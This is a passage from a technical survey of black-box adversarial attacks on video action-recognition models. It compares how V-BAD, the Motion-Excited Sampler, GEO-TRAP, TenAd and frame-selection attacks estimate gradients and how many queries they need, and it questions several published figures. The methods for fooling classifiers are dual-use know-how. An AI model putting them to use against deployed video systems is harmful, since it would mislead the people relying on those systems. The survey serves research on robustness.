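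The static pattern in an 8×8 grid is much like Bandits' tiles, because all the values in a patch change together. One likely reason for its low success rate is that it never changes, so the total perturbation can only have one value per patch, apart from clipping. A random pattern uses no more information, but the attacker draws a new one at every step, so the attack isn't confined to the same 2,048 directions.

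Replacing the grid with random groups raises the average number of queries by 56%. Random groups separate pixels that an image network has linked, so the attacker has to apply one sign to fragments from all over the clip. A grid keeps nearby pixels together, and its patches stay in the same places from step to step.

The comparison between NES and finite differences changes both the estimator and the patch size. Measuring 2,048 patches with symmetric finite differences would take 4,096 queries per step. Jiang and colleagues gave both methods a similar number of queries per step, so they used fewer patches for finite differences. About 48 queries can measure only 24 patches, fewer than one per frame. The 70% success rate of finite differences may therefore result from very coarse patches as much as from the estimator. NES still makes better use of 48 queries per step, because it can work with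 fine patches without measuring each one.

### How good the estimates are

Jiang and colleagues also computed the true gradients and compared them with the patterns and the final estimates. They used 50 clips from UCF-101 and 20 runs of the attacks.

| Pattern or estimate | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| Static pattern | 0.00007 |
| Random pattern | −0.00002 |
| Pattern from image networks | −0.00027 |
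| SR-BAD estimate | 0.0035 |
| P-BAD estimate | 0.0030 |
| V-BAD estimate | 0.0047 |

The P-BAD figure can be used to check the $\sqrt{n/d}$ rule. Jiang and colleagues gave P-BAD 96 queries per estimate, which is 48 random directions and their opposites. They don't state the frame size, but I3D usually takes 224×224 frames. For 32 such frames, the rule predicts √(48/4,816,896), or about 0.0032, close to the measured 0.0030. This calculation is not in the paper. For 112×112 frames, the rule would predict 0.0063, so the measurement also supports the assumed frame size.

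The agreement is weaker for SR-BAD. If it used V-BAD's 24 directions and random groups, its cosine should be about 0.0022, but the measured value is 0.0035. The description of the baseline doesn't explain the difference. The groups may have contained whole pixels instead of separate colour values. The gradients for a pixel's three colours are probably similar, so such groups would capture more of the gradient than entirely random ones.

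V-BAD's estimate is still 89.7 degrees from the gradient, but the differences between the cosines matter. If the loss is nearly linear, progress per query is proportional to the cosine divided by the number of queries per estimate. On that basis, V-BAD should progress about 3.1 times as fast as P-BAD, and SR-BAD about 2.3 times as fast. In untargeted attacks on I3D, P-BAD needed 3.2 times as many queries as V-BAD and 2.25 times as many as SR-BAD. The close match is probably partly luck, since the averages leave out failures and Jiang and colleagues don't say which model the cosines are for. But it suggests that the small gains in cosine explain most of V-BAD's advantage on I3D.

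More precise weights would not necessarily help. Given V-BAD's measured cosine, the formula above implies that exact weights for all 2,048 patches would raise the cosine to about 0.043, nine times its present value, but getting them from finite differences would take 85 times as many queries per step.

### Why a badly aligned pattern can help

The pattern from the image networks is meant to approximate the gradient, but its cosine with the gradient is −0.00027, which makes the two practically perpendicular. A single random pattern in 4.8 million dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.00046 in magnitude. Jiang and colleagues call the value of −0.00027 large and suggest that a wide gap between image and video models causes it, but it is large only compared with the values for the other two patterns.

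V-BAD can still use such a pattern because it measures each patch separately. Let $c_m$ be the cosine between the gradient and the pattern in patch $m$. For patches of equal size, the cosine of the whole pattern and the cosine ρ of the projection are

$$\cos(h,\nabla L)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}c_m,\qquad \rho^2=\sum_{m=1}^{M}c_m^2,$$

where $h$ is the whole pattern. In the first sum, patches that point the right way and patches that point the wrong way cancel. In the second, every patch adds something because its contribution is squared. An image network that recognised local structure but got the direction right only half the time would therefore have a cosine near zero in the table and still provide useful patches.

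The measurements fit this explanation. V-BAD's cosine is 1.34 times that of SR-BAD, so if both used the same number of groups and directions, V-BAD's patches contain about 1.8 times as much of the squared gradient. Both the grid and the image networks contribute to this difference, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the transferred pattern. The table's figures may also be averages of positive and negative values from different clips, in which case the whole pattern could align better with the gradient on some clips than −0.00027 suggests.

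An attack that used V-BAD's pattern as a single direction would gain little from it. P-RGF, an image attack by Cheng and colleagues, uses a surrogate model's gradient in this way, drawing its random directions closer to that gradient. Like V-BAD, P-RGF can reverse what the surrogate supplies if queries show that it points the wrong way, but it can reverse only the whole gradient at once. Its formula gives the surrogate no weight if the squared cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient is below roughly $1/d$. For the video clip that limit is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the squared cosine of V-BAD's pattern is 0.75 × 10⁻⁷, so P-RGF would give the pattern no weight.

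On still images, the whole surrogate gradient is more useful. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, P-RGF reduced the average number of queries from 1,309 to 745. The surrogate helped most at the start of an attack and less as the image moved away from the original. V-BAD also recomputes its pattern at every step, but Jiang and colleagues don't report whether the pattern becomes less useful as the attack proceeds.

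Ramesh Babu and colleagues take V-BAD's success as a sign that image and video models compute similar intermediate features. The results on CNN+LSTM are weak evidence for this, since that model contains an image network. Later attacks test the idea more directly because they don't use queries to correct the patterns transferred from the image network. *VideoPure* describes two such attacks, GIE and I2V, as effective against video models. Jiang and colleagues did not test how many clips would have been misclassified using the transferred patterns without queries, so it isn't clear how much V-BAD's queries contributed on CNN+LSTM.

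### How fair the comparison was

Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the two image attacks inside V-BAD instead of running them as published. This keeps the rest of the procedure the same, which makes it easier to see what the patches contribute. However, the results for P-BAD and SR-BAD are therefore not results for the original attacks. The rebuilt NES attack, for example, lacks the momentum used in the original.

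P-BAD also uses twice as many queries per estimate as V-BAD, because it has many more parameters to estimate. If the loss is nearly linear, this puts P-BAD at a disadvantage, since halving the number of directions reduces the cosine by a factor of only 1.4. With 48 queries per estimate, P-BAD might have needed about 8,200 queries in the untargeted I3D test instead of 11,571. V-BAD needed 3,642, which is still less than half of that.

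SR-BAD is based on an attack that used finite differences, which Jiang and colleagues replaced with NES because NES had done better in their 20-class test. The change therefore probably made the baseline stronger. The comparison leaves out Bandits, which came out the year before and had already reduced the number of queries needed to attack image classifiers.

The averages also exclude failed attacks, and including them changes the order of the baselines. In targeted attacks on CNN+LSTM, SR-BAD appears to need fewer queries than P-BAD, but it failed on 55 clips, while P-BAD failed on 40. Counting each failure as 300,000 queries raises the averages to about 230,000 for SR-BAD, 215,000 for P-BAD and 99,000 for V-BAD. P-BAD then needs 2.2 times as many queries as V-BAD, up from 1.9 times.

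An independent test supports V-BAD's advantage over NES. Zhang and colleagues extended NES directly to video and used it to attack I3D on UCF-101, with a smaller bound and a budget of 60,000 queries. It succeeded on 69.2% of clips, compared with 97.0% for V-BAD.

Jiang and colleagues' claim that V-BAD needs about as many queries as image attacks is also reasonable. The partial-information NES attack on Inception v3, with the same ε and access to the same output, needed a median of 49,624 queries for a targeted attack. V-BAD averaged 60,687 on I3D, whose input has 18 times as many values. But P-BAD, their baseline that applies NES to pixels without using image networks, averaged only 104,986 and succeeded on 96% of the clips. That is far below the roughly hundredfold increase over image attacks that Jiang and colleagues had expected for video.

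Like ZOO, V-BAD makes test changes too small for an ordinary file to store. For frames of 224×224 pixels, each patch direction has unit length, spread over 2,352 values. With the published settings for untargeted attacks, a typical test query shifts each value by about 0.00002, or about 1/200 of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. V-BAD would need much larger test changes against a service that accepts only ordinary video files.

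## Motion, geometry and low-rank structure as guides to the search

V-BAD takes its patterns from image networks that process one frame at a time, so they don't reflect how one frame leads to the next. The Motion-Excited Sampler, GEO-TRAP and TenAd start from random noise, as NES does, and don't need image networks. They give the noise a structure that suits a video. The Motion-Excited Sampler groups pixels by how they move. GEO-TRAP draws one frame of noise and shifts and resizes it from frame to frame. TenAd builds the whole perturbation from four short lists of numbers.

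Motion, geometry and low-rank structure can each reduce the number of values an attacker has to choose. The example used here to compare them is a clip of 16 frames at 112×112 pixels with three colour channels, which has 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values.

### Noise grouped by motion

Compressed video files already contain a rough record of motion. They store some frames in full and describe the frames in between mainly by how blocks of pixels have moved. Zhang and colleagues divide a clip into intervals of 12 frames and trace each pixel in an interval's last frame back to the first frame. The horizontal and vertical displacements form one motion map per interval. They also tried optical flow, which estimates the movement of each pixel separately, but the attack then needed more queries in seven of eight untargeted tests.

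The sampler then turns ordinary random noise $r$ into motion-aware noise $r_s$. At each pixel $(x,y)$ it looks up the displacement in the motion map $m$ and uses it as an address in the noise:

$$(u,v)=m[x,y],\qquad r_s[x,y]=r[u,v].$$

If the pixel at (1, 1) has a displacement of (4, 5), it gets the noise value stored at (4, 5), as does every other pixel in the frame with that displacement. Still pixels all have a displacement of zero, so they share a value too. For a hand waving in front of a wall, the noise has one value per colour for the whole wall and a few more for the hand.

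In the four-pixel image, suppose $a$ and $c$ show the hand while $b$ and $d$ show the wall. Grouping by motion then makes the pixels in each column share a value. In the Bandits example, sharing by column allowed the full reduction of 3.5ε, while sharing by row allowed only 1.5ε. Grouping by motion therefore helps only if pixels that move together also tend to affect the loss in the same way.

The attack otherwise uses the Bandits estimator, including its running estimate of the gradient, with this noise in place of the usual random pattern. Each step moves each value by 0.025 and uses a third query to check whether the model is now wrong. Under the untargeted bound of 0.03, a value reaches its limit after two steps in the same direction.

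Zhang and colleagues don't count the free values, but their 16×16-pixel blocks allow a rough estimate. A 112×112 frame has 7 × 7 = 49 blocks. If each block had its own displacement, the noise for a clip with 3 color channels and 16 frames would have 49 × 3 × 16 = 2,352 distinct values instead of 602,112. Tracing motion through several frames can split blocks, while a still background merges many of them, so the actual number depends on the clip. The running guess still has 602,112 values and can combine noise from different maps.

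### NES and Bandits on video

Zhang and colleagues also extended NES and Bandits to whole clips to test how well image attacks work on video. They attacked I3D and TSN2D, a version of TSN built on an image network. They chose one clip per class from the three usual datasets and Something-Something V2, which has 220,847 clips of people handling objects and requires more reasoning about time. They set ε to 0.03 and allowed 60,000 queries, and failed attacks count as 60,000 queries in the averages. The table gives the success rate and average number of queries, using motion vectors for the Motion-Excited Sampler.

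| Dataset and model | NES | Bandits | V-BAD | Motion-Excited Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2, I3D | 87.0%; 11,552 | 100%; 968 | 97.7%; 7,239 | 100%; 592 |
| Something-Something V2, TSN2D | 99.4%; 1,698 | 99.4%; 435 | 100%; 495 | 100%; 244 |
| HMDB-51, I3D | 84.3%; 13,237 | 99.8%; 4,549 | 100%; 5,064 | 100%; 3,915 |
| HMDB-51, TSN2D | 76.5%; 19,407 | 100%; 4,261 | 100%; 2,405 | 100%; 831 |
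| Kinetics-400, I3D | 89.3%; 11,423 | 99.0%; 3,697 | 99.8%; 4,047 | 99.0%; 2,717 |
| Kinetics-400, TSN2D | 71.9%; 20,698 | 97.5%; 6,149 | 99.8%; 2,623 | 99.8%; 1,715 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 69.2%; 23,531 | 89.1%; 10,590 | 97.0%; 8,819 | 98.0%; 4,748 |
| UCF-101, TSN2D | 34.7%; 41,328 | 66.3%; 24,890 | 91.1%; 17,638 | 99.0%; 5,353 |

NES comes last in every row. Bandits, which the original V-BAD tests did not include, does much better. On I3D, it needs fewer queries than V-BAD on three of the four datasets, without using any image networks. On TSN2D, V-BAD is well ahead except on Something-Something V2. TSN2D's training started from ImageNet weights, so V-BAD's ImageNet patterns may suit it for the same reason they suited CNN+LSTM.

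The Motion-Excited Sampler has the lowest average query count in every row. It needs 14% to 55% fewer queries than Bandits on I3D and 44% to 80% fewer on TSN2D. Its lead over Bandits on TSN2D with Something-Something V2 may depend on a single clip, since one failure, counted as 60,000 queries, would account for about 350 of Bandits' average of 435.

The Motion-Excited Sampler's choice of loss may also contribute to its lead. The attack lowers the margin between the two largest logits, so the attacker has to see both. In a test on 30 classes of UCF-101 against I3D, the attack needed 6,876 queries with this loss and succeeded on every clip. With a loss based on probabilities, it needed 13,217 and succeeded on 90%. The gap between the two losses is about as large as the gap between V-BAD and the Motion-Excited Sampler on the same dataset and model. Zhang and colleagues don't state which loss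 the other attacks used, and V-BAD as published needs only the top class's score. The loss mattered less on Kinetics-400, where the attack needed 2,423 queries with logits and 3,089 with probabilities.

The targeted experiments used a higher ε of 0.05 and a larger budget of 200,000 queries, and compared the Motion-Excited Sampler only with V-BAD. On Something-Something V2, the sampler needed fewer than 25,000 queries on either model, while V-BAD needed 71,791 on I3D and 52,182 on TSN2D. On HMDB-51 with TSN2D, the sampler needed about half as many queries as V-BAD and succeeded on 92% of clips, compared with 65% for V-BAD.

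### One noise frame, shifted and resized

In *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, Li, Aich and colleagues (2021) argue that a clip's motion is not necessarily the best guide to how a perturbation should change over time. Their attack, GEO-TRAP, keeps the Bandits estimator and most of the Motion-Excited Sampler's settings but replaces the motion map with random geometric transformations.

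At each step, GEO-TRAP draws one frame of random noise. For each frame $t$ of the clip, it also draws a scale $s_t$ and a shift $(a_t,b_t)$, and moves the noise value at $(u,v)$ to

$$p=s_tu+a_t,\qquad q=s_tv+b_t .$$

A scale of 2 spreads the noise out so that each value covers about two by two pixels. A scale of 0.5 shrinks it to a quarter of the frame and leaves the rest at zero. A large shift can move the noise completely out of the frame. The attack then uses the resulting clip of noise as one search direction.

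GEO-TRAP draws new noise and transformations at every step, so it doesn't refine a scale or shift that worked well. It keeps only the two queries' result for the direction as a whole, which it adds to its running guess.

For the 16-frame clip, each direction has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 noise values and 16 × 3 = 48 transformation values, or 37,680 in total. This is about a sixteenth of the clip's 602,112 values, and nearly all of the reduction comes from using the same noise frame throughout. Repeating that frame without transforming it would remove the 48 transformation values and make the search slightly smaller.

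Searching over fewer free values doesn't necessarily make an attack better, however. Li and colleagues compared GEO-TRAP's noise with repeated noise, separate noise for each frame and the Motion-Excited Sampler's noise. They computed the true gradients of 1,000 clips and measured the cosine between each gradient and the attack's first estimate of it. The attack's running guess starts at zero, so earlier steps don't affect this comparison. GEO-TRAP's noise had the highest cosine, although repeated noise has fewer free values.

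### What the reported savings compare

Li and colleagues attacked C3D, SlowFast, I3D and TPN, a network that combines features computed at several speeds. They used one clip per class from UCF-101 and four per class from Jester, whose 27 gestures look alike and differ mainly in how the hand moves. They limited the perturbation to 10/255, or about 0.039, and used the same query budgets as in the Motion-Excited Sampler tests.

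The table gives the average number of queries for untargeted attacks, including failed ones. The last two columns are for versions of GEO-TRAP that only shift the noise or only resize it.

| Dataset and model | Motion-Excited Sampler | GEO-TRAP | Shifts only | Resizing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester, C3D | 4,549 | 1,602 | 3,340 | 1,407 |
| Jester, SlowFast | 1,906 | 521 | 1,316 | 325 |
| Jester, TPN | 6,269 | 3,315 | 5,305 | 3,574 |
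| Jester, I3D | 3,029 | 1,599 | 3,943 | 1,239 |
| UCF-101, C3D | 14,336 | 11,490 | 13,145 | 9,991 |
| UCF-101, SlowFast | 4,673 | 1,547 | 3,959 | 1,510 |
| UCF-101, TPN | 20,369 | 17,716 | 18,551 | 16,847 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 7,400 | 4,887 | 9,078 | 3,755 |

Li and colleagues report that, in untargeted attacks on Jester, GEO-TRAP needs 64.78%, 72.66% and 47.21% fewer queries than the Motion-Excited Sampler on C3D, SlowFast and I3D, respectively. On UCF-101, the reductions for the same models are 20%, 67% and 34%. The abstract also gives a 73.55% reduction for targeted attacks on Jester, but that figure matches none of the four models, whose reductions range from 35% to 77%.

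On TPN, the overall average query count understates the improvement because it includes failed attacks. Both attacks fail on about 24% of UCF-101 clips, and each failure adds 60,000 queries to the total. The overall average falls by only 13%, but the average for successful attacks falls by more than 40%, from about 7,700 queries to 4,400.

In targeted attacks on UCF-101, GEO-TRAP raised the success rate on C3D from 71.1% to 85.8% and on I3D from 59.6% to 74.6%. TPN remained difficult to attack, with a success rate of only 40.0%.

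Chance is unlikely to explain GEO-TRAP's lead. In five runs of a targeted attack on I3D with Jester, at a looser bound of 16/255, GEO-TRAP's average query count ranged from 5,758 to 11,782, while the Motion-Excited Sampler's ranged from 20,290 to 25,312. But runs of the same attack vary enough that a difference of 10% or 20% between two versions of GEO-TRAP could easily be noise.

The Motion-Excited Sampler may have been at a disadvantage, though. Li and colleagues describe it as using optical flow, which is usually the weaker of its two options. They also used 16-frame clips, which contain only one complete 12-frame interval. Unless they shortened the intervals, there were hardly any motion maps to sample from. In a later comparison on C3D, TSM and TSN, Ramesh Babu and colleagues again found that GEO-TRAP needed fewer queries than the Motion-Excited Sampler, but V-BAD needed fewer than both.

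### Does motion itself help?

The ablations give stronger evidence for sharing noise values between pixels than for using motion to decide which pixels share them. Zhang and colleagues compared their motion maps with four other kinds of noise on 80 classes from Kinetics-400 and 30 from UCF-101. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Noise | Kinetics-400, I3D | Kinetics-400, TSN2D | UCF-101, I3D | UCF-101, TSN2D |
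|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each frame | 95.0%; 11,416 | 89.9%; 15,966 | 90.0%; 15,798 | 70.0%; 30,337 |
| One frame repeated | 96.3%; 8,258 | 96.3%; 8,392 | 93.3%; 22,908 | 90.0%; 16,620 |
| Random addresses | 96.3%; 10,250 | 96.2%; 9,166 | 93.3%; 13,773 | 83.3%; 17,718 |
| Consecutive addresses | 98.8%; 8,610 | 96.2%; 8,429 | 96.7%; 11,471 | 86.7%; 17,116 |
| Motion map | 100%; 3,089 | 100%; 2,494 | 100%; 6,876 | 100%; 8,399 |

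The motion map is clearly best in every column. Repeating one frame of noise does much worse, and on I3D with UCF-101 it takes more queries than using separate noise for each frame, so sharing values across frames isn't enough by itself.

The two versions with altered addresses are meant to show that the movement pattern matters. They keep still pixels at address zero, so those pixels still share a noise value, but give moving pixels random or consecutive addresses. Neighbouring addresses hold independent random values, so both changes break up the noise in the moving areas. The comparison therefore shows that moving pixels should share values, but not that motion is the best way to group them, because nobody tested blocks of a similar size that ignored motion.

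Bandits may come closest to that missing test. On Kinetics-400 with I3D, it needed 3,697 queries in the main comparison, while separate noise needed 11,416 in the ablation, although Zhang and colleagues describe both as extensions of the same image attack. They don't say whether either version used tiles. If tiles explain the difference, sharing values within fixed squares would provide most of the motion map's benefit on this model. But the two tests used different numbers of clips and possibly different losses, so tiles may not be the explanation.

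The results on TSN2D also suggest that the maps help for reasons other than motion. TSN2D scores frames separately and has no direct way to measure movement, yet the Motion-Excited Sampler gains more over Bandits on TSN2D than on I3D. A motion map can separate a moving person from a still background, which would also help against an image network. The sampler assigns maps to frames at random and draws again after every ten steps, so it doesn't match maps to the moments they describe.

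GEO-TRAP provides more direct evidence, because its noise doesn't depend on the clip. Shifting the noise by random amounts beats the Motion-Excited Sampler on C3D, SlowFast and TPN, for both datasets in the table. But shifting is the worst of the five transformations that Li and colleagues tested, across all 12 combinations of model, dataset and type of attack. Resizing alone needs fewer queries than the standard combination of shifting and resizing in nine of the 12.

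Li and colleagues suggest that GEO-TRAP works by disrupting a video's motion. Resizing the noise makes it appear to grow and shrink over time, but it also makes the noise coarser in some frames, so that neighbouring pixels share values, and concentrates it in a smaller area in others. Either change could help the attack without any motion. Giving every frame the same resized noise would remove the motion and keep these effects, but Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

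Li and colleagues also tried rotating and skewing the noise as well as moving and resizing it. This needed more queries in all 12 combinations, which they attribute to a larger search space. But for the 16-frame clip, rotation and skew add only 48 values to the existing 37,680, so the shape of the resulting noise is probably the reason. They leave open whether another way of changing the noise over time would work better.

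Some evidence supports using motion to guide the search. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack tended to fail on clips with faint or unclear motion maps. Adjusting the intervals to follow the movement more closely saved more than 10,000 queries on one clip and 30,000 on another, but these are only two examples, and the researchers had no automatic way to choose better intervals. Faint motion may not explain every failure, since one of the clips on which the attack failed was originally classified correctly with a confidence of 0.9999.

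The altered videos also affect models that take only motion as input. On Something-Something V2, an optical-flow classifier was 40.59% accurate on flow from the original videos and 12.35% accurate on flow from the adversarial ones. Any noise can interfere with the calculation of optical flow, though, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same test with videos from Bandits or V-BAD. They also didn't run the noise ablations on this dataset, where motion should matter most.

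### TenAd: a perturbation made from four lists

Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025), in *TenAd*, reduce the search much further. They treat a video as a fourth-order tensor, which is an array with four indices, one each for the column, row, colour and frame. Their attack allows only rank-one perturbations, in which each value is a product of four numbers:

$$E[w,h,c,t]=\lambda\,\alpha_w\,\beta_h\,\gamma_c\,\tau_t .$$

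The attacker chooses one number α for each column, one β for each row, one γ for each colour and one τ for each frame, while λ sets the overall strength. For the 16-frame clip this takes 112 + 112 + 3 + 16 = 243 numbers instead of 602,112. A sum of several rank-one perturbations would be more flexible, but Haghjooei and Rezghi report that one was enough.

The four-pixel image shows how this works on a single frame. If the top and bottom rows have the factors 2 and 0.5, and the left and right columns have the factors 1 and −0.5, their products are (2, −1, 0.5, −0.25). This pattern differs from the gradient (2, −1, 0.5, 0) only at $d$. Moving against it reaches the decision boundary at an l2 distance of 0.1317, close to the shortest possible, 0.1309.

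This example has two rows and two columns, so it has as many factors as pixels and saves nothing. On a real video, the restriction is severe because every frame gets the same plaid-like pattern, and the frame's multiplier τ can only strengthen it, weaken it or reverse its sign. Unlike noise grouped by a motion map, the pattern can't follow an object across the screen.

To choose the four lists, TenAd adapts OPT's label-only search for the shortest distance to the decision boundary. At each step, TenAd does the following:

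1. It measures the distance to the boundary for the current four lists.
2. It changes one list slightly in a random direction, leaves the other three alone and measures the distance again.
3. It repeats this for the other lists and uses the four differences to estimate how each list should change.
4. It updates all four lists to shorten the distance.

The attacker can also start from the main patterns in the clip, which a tensor decomposition extracts without querying the model. The first few patterns describe broad features, and later ones describe finer detail.

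### Why 22 queries may not mean what it seems to

Haghjooei and Rezghi tested untargeted attacks on C3D, using 16-frame clips and no perturbation bound. TenAd succeeded on 98.1% of UCF-101 clips with an average of 22.47 queries and on 99.2% of HMDB-51 clips with 22.36. In the same tests, V-BAD succeeded on 87% of UCF-101 clips with an average of 71,481 queries and on 95% of HMDB-51 clips with 68,584.

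An average of 22 queries is too few for almost any search. Each update needs five distances to the boundary, and OPT used at least ten queries per distance in the earlier example. Even at four queries per distance, TenAd could finish only one update. Unless the count leaves out some queries, its final pattern must be close to the starting one, and the result mainly shows that C3D is easy to fool with a plaid pattern of unlimited strength. Square Attack's starting stripes fooled VGG-16 in a similar way.

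The size of TenAd's changes is also unclear. Haghjooei and Rezghi report a mean absolute change on HMDB-51 of 73.41 averaged over the whole video and 4.59 averaged over only the altered frames. These figures should be equal because TenAd alters every frame, but the first is 16 times the second, and 16 is also the number of frames. An average change of 4.59 levels on the 0 to 255 scale seems more plausible. For V-BAD, the corresponding figures are 59.59 and 3.72, and the larger one would be impossible under V-BAD's usual bound of about 13 levels.

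Their visual similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Identical pictures score 1, so TenAd's 0.39 on HMDB-51 suggests visible changes. But V-BAD scores 0.00008, which is far too low for changes of a few levels per pixel, so the scores are weak evidence for the claim that TenAd's changes are imperceptible.

Another example raises doubts about whether the altered videos are valid inputs. Haghjooei and Rezghi describe adding a large constant, such as 256, to every value and getting frames that looked almost the same but fooled the classifier. A pixel value stored in eight bits wraps around after 255, so adding exactly 256 restores the original picture. The classifier may have received the unwrapped numbers, far outside the valid range, while the displayed frames had wrapped around. The published equations don't limit the altered values to the valid range, but an attacker couldn't send out-of-range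 values to a service in an ordinary video file.

The comparison with V-BAD is also unusually favourable to TenAd. Ramesh Babu and colleagues found that V-BAD averaged 4,890 queries on UCF-101 and 4,107 on HMDB-51 against the same type of model, about 1/15 and 1/17 of the figures above. Haghjooei and Rezghi also count 602,112 free values for V-BAD, but its 8×8 grid would leave only 16 × 64 = 1,024 weights on this clip.

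The TenAd paper doesn't compare its attack with GEO-TRAP or the Motion-Excited Sampler, or with OPT on the same clips. Running OPT with and without the rank-one restriction, under the same perturbation bound, would show how many queries the restriction saves.

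## Attacking only selected frames and regions

GEO-TRAP and TenAd give the noise a structure but still alter every frame. An attacker can also shrink the search by changing only a few frames, or only part of each. Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, and the background often has little effect on the predicted action, so perturbing much of the clip may not be worthwhile. However, the attacker has to find out which frames and regions matter, and testing them on the target model also takes queries.

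### Fewer values, larger changes

An attacker who perturbs only half of each of four frames in the 16-frame example clip changes 75,264 of its 602,112 values. As with Bandits' tiles and V-BAD's patches, this saves queries only if those values contain more than their proportional share of the squared gradient. If a quarter of the values contain half of the squared gradient, the attacker needs half as many directions to reach the same cosine similarity with the true gradient.

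Even a good selection may not speed up PGD. A sign step moves every selected value by the same amount, so leaving values out makes the step shorter. If the loss is nearly linear, the drop in loss per step is proportional to the square root of the selection's share of the squared gradient, and that share can only fall as the selection shrinks. Selection should therefore suit attacks such as OPT better, because they minimise the total length of the change.

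The four-pixel image shows the effect on visibility more clearly. Its loss starts at 0.3 and has slopes of 2, −1, 0.5 and 0 for the four pixels. The table gives the change needed to reach the decision boundary.

| Pixels changed | Change to each | Average over all four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.150 | 0.038 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0.086 | 0.064 |

An attack that alters fewer pixels has to change each one more, but the average change over the whole clip falls. Most papers on these attacks report this average, which they call mean absolute perturbation, on the 0 to 255 scale. The reported average can therefore fall while the altered pixels become more conspicuous.

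### The heuristic attack: ranking the frames

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, added frame and region selection to OPT. Their attack uses the top class and its probability, though OPT itself needs only the label. It starts with the direction from the original clip to a clip of another class, and then narrows that direction:

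1. A saliency detector marks the part of each frame that stands out most, and the attack sets the direction to zero everywhere else. It keeps 60% of each frame in untargeted attacks and 80% in targeted ones.
2. The attack restores one frame at a time to the original and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, a high probability for that label means that the frame matters little.
3. Starting with the least important frame, the attack removes frames from the direction for good. It accepts a removal if the clip is still misclassified and the mean change at the decision boundary is below a set limit, or lower than before.
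4. OPT adjusts the remaining direction to shorten the distance to the boundary.

The saliency detector needs no queries, and ranking 16 frames takes 16 queries. Removing frames takes more queries because each distance measurement requires a binary search, and the attack repeats the process for several starting clips. In all, choosing frames took about 12% of the queries in untargeted attacks and 39.75% in targeted ones.

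Wei and colleagues tested the attack on C3D and on LRCN, a CNN+LSTM model that uses Inception v3 to process the frames. The table gives the median number of queries for untargeted attacks.

| Dataset and model | OPT | With selected frames | With selected frames and regions | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 17,998 | 16,292 | 12,940 | 28.1% |
| UCF-101, LRCN | 12,360 | 14,714 | 8,422 | 31.9% |
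| HMDB-51, C3D | 14,510 | 13,537 | 10,616 | 26.8% |
| HMDB-51, LRCN | 18,655 | 15,370 | 13,312 | 28.6% |

The paper claims more than 28% fewer queries on both datasets, but only three of the four tests show a reduction that large. Selecting frames alone had an inconsistent effect, ranging from 18% fewer queries to 19% more. Most of the reduction came from attacking only the salient regions, which can be found without querying the model.

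Selection reduced the mean change over the whole clip in three of the four tests and left it almost the same in the fourth, but the mean change within the altered regions grew in all four. On C3D with UCF-101, for example, the mean over the whole clip fell from 4.3 levels to 3.0, while the mean over the altered pixels rose to 5.5.

In targeted attacks, frame selection alone raised the number of queries by about half on C3D with UCF-101. The full method used 8% to 29% fewer queries than OPT across the four tests, but in three of them it ended with a larger mean change. On LRCN with HMDB-51, the mean change was 12.8 levels, compared with 3.9 for OPT. Wei and colleagues think the restricted directions led the search into poor local solutions, where it stopped early, so some of the saving in queries comes from accepting a worse result.

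### The 2021 sparse attack: an agent that removes frames

Wang, Sha and Yang (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, tested an attack that replaces the ranking with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. They stopped every attack at the same mean change, which makes the query counts easier to compare.

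The agent observes the difference between the original clip and a clip of another class, with the parts it has already removed set to zero. At each step, it removes one more frame from that difference. It receives a reward of 1 for each removal after which the model still returns a wrong label, or the target label in a targeted attack. It receives 0 if the removal undoes the misclassification and −1 if it picks a frame it has already removed, and either outcome ends the run.

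The attacker trains the agent on clips from all classes. The attacker can then use it as is for untargeted attacks, but for targeted attacks fine-tunes it on each new clip, with the target class's probability as the reward for a successful removal. In targeted attacks, the saliency detector keeps the salient regions of both the original clip and the target clip. The heuristic attack used only the original clip's salient regions, which may have little to do with the target class.

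After trying 100 starting clips, the attack keeps the direction with the smallest mean change at the boundary and improves it with Sign-OPT. The tests stopped at a mean change of 3 levels in untargeted attacks and 9 in targeted ones, or after 1,000 steps. Untargeted attacks took the following average numbers of queries:

| Dataset and model | OPT | Heuristic attack | Sign-OPT alone | Sparse attack |
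|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 54,314 | 49,649 | 13,306 | 4,173 |
| UCF-101, LRCN | 12,012 | 12,585 | 4,945 | 2,202 |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 21,328 | 29,071 | 4,274 | 2,637 |
| HMDB-51, LRCN | 24,857 | 29,340 | 4,458 | 2,704 |

The sparse attack needed 38% to 69% fewer queries than Sign-OPT alone in untargeted attacks, and 34% to 59% fewer in targeted ones. Replacing OPT with Sign-OPT made a larger difference in every test, so much of the sparse attack's lead over the heuristic attack comes from the optimiser.

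The heuristic attack needed more queries on average than OPT in three of the four untargeted tests and in all four targeted ones. This casts doubt on the earlier 28% figure, although the averages come from a competitor's rerun and neither attack reached the limit on every C3D clip.

The stopping rule may also favour the sparse attack. On C3D with UCF-101, the sparse attack left 70% of the pixels unchanged and had a mean change of 2.4 levels over the whole clip, so the pixels it altered changed by about 8 levels on average. Sign-OPT had a mean change of 2.9 levels, spread over every pixel. A rule that limited the largest change to any pixel would probably reduce the sparse attack's advantage.

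The query counts also exclude pretraining, which took an average of 17,600 queries for untargeted attacks and 30,052 for targeted ones. An attacker with a single clip would do better with Sign-OPT alone, since pretraining takes more queries than the whole Sign-OPT attack in every untargeted test. The savings in the table make up for the pretraining queries after two to eleven untargeted attacks, roughly as Wang and colleagues say. Even after pretraining, about 60% of the queries in an untargeted attack are used to improve the perturbation, and the rest are used to run the agent.

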